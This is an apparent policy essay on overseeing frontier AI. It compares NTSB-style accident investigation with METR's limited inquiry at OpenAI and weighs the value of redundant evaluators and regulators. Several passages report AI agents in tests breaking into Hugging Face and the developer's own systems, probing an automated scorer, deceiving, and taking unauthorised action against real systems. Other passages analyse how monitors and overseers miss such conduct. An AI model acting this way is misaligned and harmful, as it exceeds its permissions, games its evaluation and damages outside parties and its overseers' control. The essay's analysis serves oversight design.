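| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | The developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened |
| Air accidents in the United States | Immediately | The accident |

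If the Hugging Face and Irregular incidents had been reportable, the companies would have had 15 days to report them under the present deadline and 48 hours under the proposed one. OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4 under the present deadline or July 22 under the proposed one. It went public on July 21. Anthropic identified its incidents on July 24, so its report would have been due on August 8 or July 26. It told the victims on July 27, well before the present deadline but after the proposed one.

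A shorter deadline matters most when the same flaw could still endanger other people. Fifteen days is far too long to wait before disclosing a faulty test environment that rival developers may be using. With a 48-hour deadline, a company would know little when it reports, and its first account may be wrong. But SB 53 already lets developers amend a report, so the first one could be brief.

Neither deadline would have helped with the April incidents, because the reporting period would not have started until July. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to two saves at most 13 days, whereas nobody noticed the earliest of these incidents for more than 80 days. A company that doesn't check its logs also never has to report. The FRONTIER Act's test of reasonable belief makes evidence harder to ignore, but it doesn't require anyone to look for it. Requiring developers to review the logs of every high-risk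 evaluation within, say, a week would probably uncover incidents sooner than a shorter reporting deadline would.

Employees can also report problems. SB 53 protects developers' safety staff who report certain dangers to the authorities, but legislators removed the protection for contractors before the bill passed. In the Irregular cases, a contractor's staff had built the test environment. The November report recommends extending the protection to contractors and former employees.

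### Why air-accident investigators left the regulator

In May 1935, an airliner crashed in Missouri and killed five people, including US Senator Bronson Cutting. The federal Bureau of Air Commerce regulated the airlines, ran the radio navigation aids, and investigated accidents. It mainly blamed the airline for the crash. A Senate committee also investigated and blamed the bureau, partly for failures in its navigation aids.

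Congress tried several arrangements over the following decades. Today's investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), began work in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the FAA. Congress made the board fully independent in 1974, explaining that an investigation may lead to conclusions critical of a government agency or its officials. An investigator who works for the regulator might have to say that a colleague approved a dangerous design or ignored a warning.

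Airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and recordings. The board can enter the site, inspect and test the evidence, and compel witnesses to testify. It takes precedence over other federal investigators unless the crash appears to be a crime. Because it cannot employ an expert on every engine and aircraft, it lets the manufacturer, the airline, the FAA and the unions supply specialists, who help collect the facts. They can also suggest conclusions, but only the board decides what caused the accident. Companies may not send lawyers or insurers to take part.

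Courts may not use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though they can use much of the factual material its investigators collect. This restriction keeps the inquiry focused on preventing future accidents and probably makes people more willing to talk.

The NTSB makes recommendations to whoever can act, such as the FAA, a manufacturer or a state, but it cannot write safety rules, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. When it sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing, either with a timetable or with reasons for refusing. The board can make recommendations before an investigation is finished. In September 2019, before Indonesia published its final report on the first 737 MAX crash, the NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing re-examine its assumptions about how pilots react to several alarms at once.

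Recipients have adopted about four in five of the board's recommendations, by its own count, but sometimes very slowly. In 1996, a Boeing 747 exploded off New York, killing 230 people. That December, the board recommended that the FAA address flammable vapour in fuel tanks, and the FAA issued its rule in 2008.

Giving the NTSB the power to make rules might have saved time in that case. But the board would then have to weigh costs, negotiate with the industry and, after a later accident, judge its own rule. The current arrangement passes the interdependence test because the board has a legal right to the evidence and the public can see whether the regulator has responded.

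### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR had none of the NTSB's powers when it investigated the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

| | NTSB | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | The board | METR and OpenAI by agreement, with dates chosen by OpenAI |
| Access to evidence | A legal right | Whatever OpenAI agreed to provide |
| The company's influence on the report | It can suggest conclusions | It commented on drafts and could redact any non-public information |
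| Who pays | Taxpayers | METR's donors, with free computing credits from OpenAI |
| Who has to respond | The transportation secretary, within 90 days | Nobody |

METR's report gives the period under investigation as June 26 to July 13, while Fortune gave it as July 7 to 13. Almost all the records METR read date from July 7 or later. Even the longer period leaves out a good deal of the agents' activity. OpenAI's technical report dates their first confirmed upload to Hugging Face to May 26, and they were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems until July 19.

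The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions or worked together. Six closely resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added one about whether the test itself had contributed. The two sides ruled out questions about how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company had handled the incident and whether its planned fixes would work. An air-accident report with these limits could describe what the pilots did but not examine the airline's training or maintenance.

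Within those limits, OpenAI was fairly cooperative. METR had planned to spend two days on site and started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided a larger set, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. That was sensible containment, but it prevented the investigators from repeating the behaviour under controlled conditions, which METR wants future investigators to be able to do, according to The Decoder.

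METR took no fee, and it could have paid for the $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI donated. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and the credits were worth less than 1% of that. But OpenAI also gave METR help that other customers cannot simply buy. It raised the limit on how much text METR could process per minute to ten times the original level, and switched off safeguards that had been blocking the analysis.

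METR depends on good relations with AI companies, including OpenAI, and doesn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It admits in its report that these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR said that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

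### An investigation by a related model

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the analysis. Sol agents were also under investigation, since 122 of the transcripts in the larger set came from them.

METR describes several problems with its analysis agents. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found no case in which Sol had lied about its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

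Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators, called the work a "slop-vestigation", The Next Web reports. Without AI, however, a comparable investigation would have been impossible in the time available. The investigators might have done better to have another developer's model repeat the analysis, and then look into every disagreement. That would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor's model, unless they could run a suitable open model on their own machines. People could also have read a random sample of the records in full to estimate how often the analysis agents were wrong.

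The investigation was still useful. OpenAI lists the agents' attempts to find solutions online as a primary cause of the incident, though it also describes their preoccupation with the automated scorer. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how that scorer worked. The two explanations suggest different fixes, because hiding the answers better would do little to stop agents that already have the answer and are worried about how it will be scored.

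METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims, so no independent party has established why the warning in May led to no action. That is arguably the most important question for preventing another incident. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that AI companies should give a neutral party the kind of access that the NTSB has. If they won't, the commenter wrote, legislators should consider requiring it for sufficiently severe incidents.

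### An investigating role for California's emergency office

A current proposal would have California's Office of Emergency Services investigate incidents as well as receive reports of them. The office now reviews the reports developers submit, and from January 2027 it must give the legislature and the governor a yearly summary without company names. It can share individual reports with other authorities, but the public has no right to see them. *Trust but Verify* lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California still has to make.

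The office has some advantages as an investigator. It doesn't license AI developers or their verifiers, so it would not be judging its own approvals, and it will already have the first report. But it is an emergency agency with no record of examining AI models, and it would need legal powers to preserve logs, enter premises and interview staff. It could hire METR or a security firm for the technical work, as long as the office set the scope and could widen it. The investigators would then have a right to evidence that OpenAI was free to withhold from METR.

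The choice has two drawbacks. First, if the office received an early warning and did nothing, it would later have to investigate its own inaction, which is the problem that led Congress to separate the NTSB from the regulator. The state would need another body, such as its auditor, to take over those investigations. Second, engineers will be less frank with state investigators if their statements may be used in a later lawsuit, and California's attorney general is already suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A rule like the NTSB's, which keeps the report but not the underlying facts out of court, would make engineers less afraid to speak without protecting the company from liability.

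An investigating body also needs enough cases to learn from. These shouldn't be hard to find, since in May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

### The parts that can move

Detection and containment have to stay with the developer, because they fail the interdependence test if a separate body would need hours to get access or permission. Others can also watch for attacks, and the government can keep an emergency power to order a shutdown, but the developer still needs staff who can stop a run themselves. A contractor running a test needs the same ability to stop it, and the contract should specify who watches the logs at night.

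Notification can be divided between the party that discovers an incident and a public office. The developer or contractor that discovers the incident should tell the victims directly, since going through an agency would only add delay. The public office can receive the reports and warn other companies. Both duties are easy to specify and check because each consists of a message, a recipient and a deadline.

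Investigation passes the interdependence test if the investigator has a legal right to the evidence and the developer must preserve it from the first hour of an incident. A government can contract out only part of the work. It can pay a firm to reconstruct events from the logs, and another team can check the result. But the contract can't specify in advance what the evidence will reveal, so a public body has to decide which questions to pursue and when the inquiry is finished.

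Only the developer can make most repairs, but an outside tester can rerun the failed evaluation in an environment that a different team has checked for internet access. A public body is well suited to recommending changes to standards and tests after incidents, because it can compare incidents across companies and has no product to protect. It has to publish more than once a year, and standard-setters should have to respond to its recommendations by a fixed date, as the U.S. transportation secretary does for those of the National Transportation Safety Board.

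## Several overseers for the same function

In July 2026, Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the agents that OpenAI's had missed. Nobody had planned this overlap, but it worked because two companies were watching for trouble and had different information. A government could create such overlaps deliberately. How much they would help depends on how the overseers share the work, and there are three possible designs:

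- Divided coverage: each overseer checks for a different risk. One tests whether a model helps with biological weapons, another whether it helps with cyberattacks.
- Duplication: each overseer repeats the whole check on the same system.
- Choice: several overseers are qualified, and the company picks one. Regulatory markets work this way, and so does the FRONTIER Act's scheme for independent verification organizations.

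Only duplication gives the public a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two overseers each miss 10% of dangerous systems and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent.

| Design | Dangerous systems that get through | Safe systems rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Each covers a different risk, and either can block the system | 10% | 9.75% |
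| Both check everything, and either can block the system | 1% | 9.75% |
| The company needs one pass and can try both | 19% | 0.25% |

If both overseers check everything, a dangerous system gets through only when both miss it, which happens 1% of the time (10% of 10%). If the company can shop around for a pass, a mistake by either overseer is enough to let a dangerous system through. The top row assumes that each dangerous system has only one danger, and ignores the few that the wrong specialist rejects by accident. The overseers are equally skilled in all three rows, so the large differences come only from who checks what and how the verdicts count.

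### Landau's case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic argument for duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He begins with a flight on which the airliner's rudder malfunctioned, but the pilot used other features of the aircraft to compensate and landed safely. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are very redundant, and asked why reformers of public administration treated every overlap between agencies as waste.

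Landau used car brakes as an example. If a braking circuit fails one time in ten, two independent circuits fail together one time in a hundred, and three one time in a thousand. An organisation can therefore be more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the failure of one part does not damage the others. Landau thought the US Constitution worked this way, with its two legislative chambers, its courts, and its separate federal and state governments.

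He also warns, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that managers often organise as if they knew the right solution when they do not. With only the minimum number of parts, he writes, "error could not be detected". The warning applies well to AI evaluation, because nobody yet knows which tests best predict danger. If a government chose one method and one evaluator, it would have nothing to compare the results with.

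Comparing two evaluators' results can also give an estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose one evaluator finds 20 faults in a model, the other finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second evaluator found 12 of the first's 20, or 60%, so its 15 faults are probably about 60% of the total, which would be 25. Together they have found 23, so about two remain. If they had only five faults in common, the same method would suggest a total of 60, half of them still undiscovered. Biologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. The method assumes that the evaluators search independently. If both overlook the same kind of fault, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

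### Sagan's reply

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that more guards could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways this can happen, all of which could affect AI evaluators.

The first is common-cause failure, in which one flaw defeats several checks. Each extra guard, for example, might secretly be working for the attackers, and a single insider can help them past all the others. With AI, two evaluators might both receive a version of the model that differs from the one customers use, and both would then be wrong however good their tests were.

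Suppose two evaluators each miss 10% of dangers, and half of each one's misses come from a shared cause. That cause makes both evaluators miss 5% of dangers. Each independently misses about 5.3% of the other 95%. The chance that both miss a danger is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053², or about 5.3%.

| Number of checks | Chance that all miss, if mistakes are independent | Chance that all miss, if half of each check's misses have a shared cause |
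|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

If the evaluators' errors have a shared cause, the second evaluator removes about half of the risk and the third removes almost nothing. Adding more evaluators cannot bring the risk below 5%. The government would do better to find and remove the shared cause, for instance by checking that the evaluators have the right version of the model.

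Sagan's second problem is shirking. People who know that somebody else is on guard may watch less carefully, as Anthropic and Irregular seem to have done over internet access on the test machines. If carelessness led two evaluators to miss 32% of dangers each instead of 10%, both would miss about 10% of the same dangers, so the public would be no safer than with one careful evaluator.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that have their own policy preferences and can shirk, whereas earlier theories took agencies' behaviour as given. Adding agencies can help a government whose aims the agencies don't share. If one agency does share them, adding others can backfire, because each may leave the work to the rest. This suggests that a government with one good evaluator should be careful about adding more without giving each a reason to work hard, for example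 by publishing each one's results separately.

The third problem is overcompensation, which means taking bigger risks because a backup exists. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals. Some of those who approved the launch in unusually cold weather trusted the second seal to hold if the first failed, but the cold stiffened both. An AI developer might release a riskier model because several outside organisations had tested it. If two independent checks cut the share of dangerous systems missed to a tenth of what it was, but the developer responded by submitting ten times as many dangerous systems, the same number would get through as before.

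Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated a simple security system as its managers added guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-cause failure. A simulation shows only that a mechanism can work under the model's assumptions, and nobody has measured how strongly any of the three affects AI evaluators. But Sagan's argument does undermine the usual reason for duplicating checks, which is that multiplying their small chances of failure gives an even smaller one. That calculation assumes each overseer is as careful as it would be alone.

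### The cost of a second veto

A second overseer who can block a release will also block some safe systems. If each overseer independently rejects 5% of safe systems, together they reject 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. With three overseers, the figure is about 14%.

Whether adding overseers is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous systems are and how much harm they do. Suppose that 10 systems in 1,000 are dangerous. Compared with one overseer, two who can each veto a system stop 0.9 more dangerous systems on average and wrongly reject about 47 more safe ones. That is about 52 extra wrong rejections for each extra dangerous system stopped. The ratio rises to about 99 if half of the overseers' misses have a shared cause and their wrong rejections are still independent. This might be worthwhile for a danger that could kill thousands of people, but probably not for an ordinary product defect.

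When two overseers disagree, the decision-maker could ask a third and follow the majority, instead of letting either one veto the system. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, this arrangement would miss 2.8% of dangerous systems and wrongly reject 0.7% of safe ones, both better than a single overseer. The third overseer would have to examine only about one safe system in ten and one dangerous system in five or six. However, two mediocre overseers could outvote the only one who discovered a new danger. The decision-maker should therefore consider the overseers' reasons as well as their votes, and treat a demonstrated danger differently from a difference of opinion.

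### Separating regulators to prevent collusion

The overseers discussed so far make honest mistakes. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, consider regulators who might accept favours from a firm in return for hiding what they know. They find that splitting the regulatory tasks and the means of monitoring among several regulators can make capture harder. Each regulator knows about a different part of the firm, so this arrangement divides coverage rather than duplicating it.

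An example with invented numbers shows why. An AI developer has one fault in its cyber defences and another in its biological safeguards. Keeping both secret would be worth $10 million to it, because it could release its model on time. Keeping only one secret would be worth $1 million, because the other fault would still delay the release.

A single overseer who knew about both faults could demand almost $10 million to keep quiet. To keep that overseer honest, the government would have to make honesty worth at least as much, through rewards or the threat of losing a licence. Suppose instead that two overseers each know about one fault and don't know what the other will report. If one of them wants to make an offer that the developer will accept whatever the other overseer reports, the price can't exceed $1 million. The government then has to make honesty worth only $1 million to each overseer,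 or $2 million altogether. Instead of cash, the developer could offer future contracts, better access or the prospect of a job.

The result holds only if the overseers make such safe offers. An overseer willing to gamble could demand close to $9 million and hope that the other also kept quiet. The overseers must also be unable to pool what they know. If they agreed to act together, they could demand as much as a single overseer.

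This conflicts with safety, because overseers sometimes need to compare notes to recognise a danger. A government could ease the conflict by having each overseer file its findings with a public body before discussing them with the others. The overseers could then share information without being able to agree to hide the findings they had filed.

Separate regulators can also coordinate badly, even if they are all honest. Martimort (1999), in *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, finds that a firm profits less from its private information when it has two regulators instead of one, but that the outcome is also less efficient. Fiocco and Scarpa, in *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, study two monopolies that sell similar goods. If regulators know the firms' costs, a separate agency for each monopoly keeps prices lower than a single agency would, but taxpayers pay so much in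 subsidies that a single agency is better overall. If the costs are secret and the firms are good at lobbying, this drawback has to be weighed against the fact that separate agencies are harder to capture.

These models give a reason to compare the harm done by the industry's influence with the harm poor coordination would do. They are models of prices and subsidies, though, so they don't show how many AI overseers a country should have. Coordination matters more for urgent decisions, as it did when three British authorities with no clear leader had to rescue Northern Rock. Routine evaluation leaves more time to reconcile different findings, so the case for separate bodies is stronger there.

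### How independent AI evaluators are of one another

Most discussions of independence are about whether an evaluator is independent of the developer. For duplication, evaluators also have to be independent of one another, and they share a good deal:

- Test software and questions. METR and Apollo Research have both used Inspect, free testing software published by the UK AI Security Institute. Sharing it saves work and makes results easier to compare, but an undetected error in it could affect several evaluators at once. Public benchmarks carry a similar risk, since a developer may have trained its model on the questions.
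- Access. The developer gives each evaluator its version of the model, and decides which logs and staff it may consult. Two evaluators can then overlook the same hidden problem even if they use entirely different tests.
- Money. The UK institute is also one of METR's donors. There is no evidence that this has influenced METR's findings, but a cut in the institute's budget could weaken two evaluators at the same time.
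- AI tools. METR used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate an incident in which Sol had taken part. If evaluators all rely on the same few models to read transcripts, they may all overlook whatever those models overlook.
- Contractors. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all had incidents in tests with Irregular.

It is hard to find a case where two bodies separately ran the same full check on one AI model and published both results. The nearest examples are only partly duplicates. METR and Apollo both looked at whether Sol could recognise a test, but they measured different things. The American and British institutes reported jointly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate reports would have been. METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research almost matched the company's own, but METR used Anthropic's data, so it was checking the company's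 reasoning more than its data.

In July 2026, separate organisations did corroborate one another on a broader question. The UK institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. Because the organisations ran different tests on various models, a fault in one test or one model is unlikely to explain all the accounts. Together they are good evidence that the problem is real, though they do not show whether a particular model is safe.

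Involving many governments doesn't guarantee duplication either. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated, so a developer can operate in all twenty jurisdictions and face just one such requirement.

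A government that wants real duplication could start by asking two evaluators to list their tests, software, funders, access terms and AI tools, and then change anything the lists share. It might give one team the developer's logs and have the other test the public product covertly. Both teams would still study the same model, so some shared causes of error would remain. The government could estimate how much these matter by planting known faults and counting how often both teams miss the same one.

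### The FRONTIER Act and state laws

In the United States, the debate over whether to have one overseer or several is mainly about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for catastrophic risk disclosures, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's office says the ban is aimed at laws like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could keep their general laws, rules for companies that use or deploy AI, protections for minors and conditions on their own purchases.

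The bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receiving incident reports and enforcing many of the developers' duties. It would therefore reduce duplication in writing the rules but keep it in enforcement. This combination has clear advantages, because developers would have one set of requirements to follow and a state could still sue if the federal attorney general ignored a violation. At the federal level, only the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders, so no other federal official could issue one if the Secretary failed to act.

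The sponsors want to avoid a patchwork of state rules. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026), they promise developers clear rules and a single national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), makes a similar case. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He added that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

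Contradictory duties are a problem, but these examples are weak arguments for preempting frontier safety laws, which put their heaviest duties on the largest developers. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the group's assumptions, and that $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The group counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, few of them about catastrophic risk. The estimate therefore shows little about what it costs a developer to comply with both SB 53 and SB 315.

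State officials worry that Congress will stop them from acting and then do too little itself. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) quotes their warning that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* reports that 36 attorneys general had earlier argued that broad preemption would prevent states from responding quickly to new risks. Neither letter was about the FRONTIER Act, which is narrower and whose preemption has no three-year limit.

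Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was one of the 203 lawmakers. He had proposed a bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, the kinds of duty the FRONTIER Act would take away from states. His bill died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia still thinks coverage should be divided, with the federal government addressing catastrophic risks that cross state lines and states dealing with children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

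The states' strongest argument is that they can try different approaches. Illinois has required audits, and California has started by regulating auditors. If Congress had imposed one approach before either state acted, nobody could compare the two. Congress has also borrowed from the states. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) describes the June draft as a way to "federalize" the leading laws of California, New York and Illinois. However, having several state laws adds less checking than it might seem, because a developer could send the same safety framework to several states, and one auditor's report could satisfy more than one of them.

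### A federal minimum instead of a ceiling

On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would make the preemption clause a floor. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), state laws that protect people more than the federal law would survive, and weaker ones would be preempted.

For example, if the new version kept the July bill's 72-hour incident-reporting deadline, it would override California's current 15-day limit but not the proposed 48-hour limit. Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require reports within 24 hours, but only for incidents that kill someone. A court or an agency would then have to decide whether a law with a shorter deadline but narrower coverage was more protective overall.

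A floor would let states react to new dangers without waiting for Congress, but developers might still have to follow several sets of rules. It would also let a state require a second evaluation by a different team, which would duplicate the first. As of November 29, Trahan had not released the full text. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

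### Proposals for a single regulator

A proposed California ballot initiative would have combined most oversight functions in a seven-member California AI Safety Commission. In January 2026, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) described its powers. The commission would have:

- registered frontier AI companies and reviewed their plans for preventing harm;
- issued, changed or revoked their certificates each year;
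- delayed increases in AI capabilities in limited circumstances;
- certified independent evaluators, carried out audits and investigated companies;
- issued emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophes.

Companies would have paid for the commission through fees, including a yearly charge of up to 0.5% of their California revenue. A developer earning $2 billion in the state could have owed $10 million a year, as much as CAISSI's whole budget. The analyst expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Fines for some violations could have reached 20% of a company's California revenue.

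Combining these functions would solve many interdependence problems, because the people who learned of a danger would work for the body that could stop it. But if the commission certified a company that later caused a disaster, it would have to investigate its own decision. As a safeguard against an inactive commission, the initiative would have let certain private individuals and organisations sue companies that broke the rules. They could have acted as a second enforcer, but only if they could find out about the violations.

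In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The British government's AI update earlier that month had listed no bill on frontier AI. Britain now relies mainly on existing regulators, each responsible for a field such as data protection, finance or broadcasting. A single regulator could cover risks that fall between these fields, and people would know whom to hold responsible. But it would need the existing regulators' expertise, because someone who understands AI models may know little about bank lending or medical devices.

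| Proposal | What it would unify | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Rules on disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting | In committee; lapses on January 3, 2027 |
| Trahan's revision | Minimum rules in these areas, with stricter state laws surviving | Outline only |
| California AI Safety Commission | Most oversight functions within the state | A proposed ballot initiative in January; apparently not law, since the governor's experts recommended creating emergency powers in November |
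| Single UK regulator | Regulation of AI across different fields | A parliamentary committee's recommendation, with no binding force |

A country with one regulator can still duplicate its checks. The regulator could hire two evaluation teams that use different methods, keep them apart until both have reported, and send any disagreement to a third team. But if fifty state regulators all relied on the same report, they would have only one evaluation among them.
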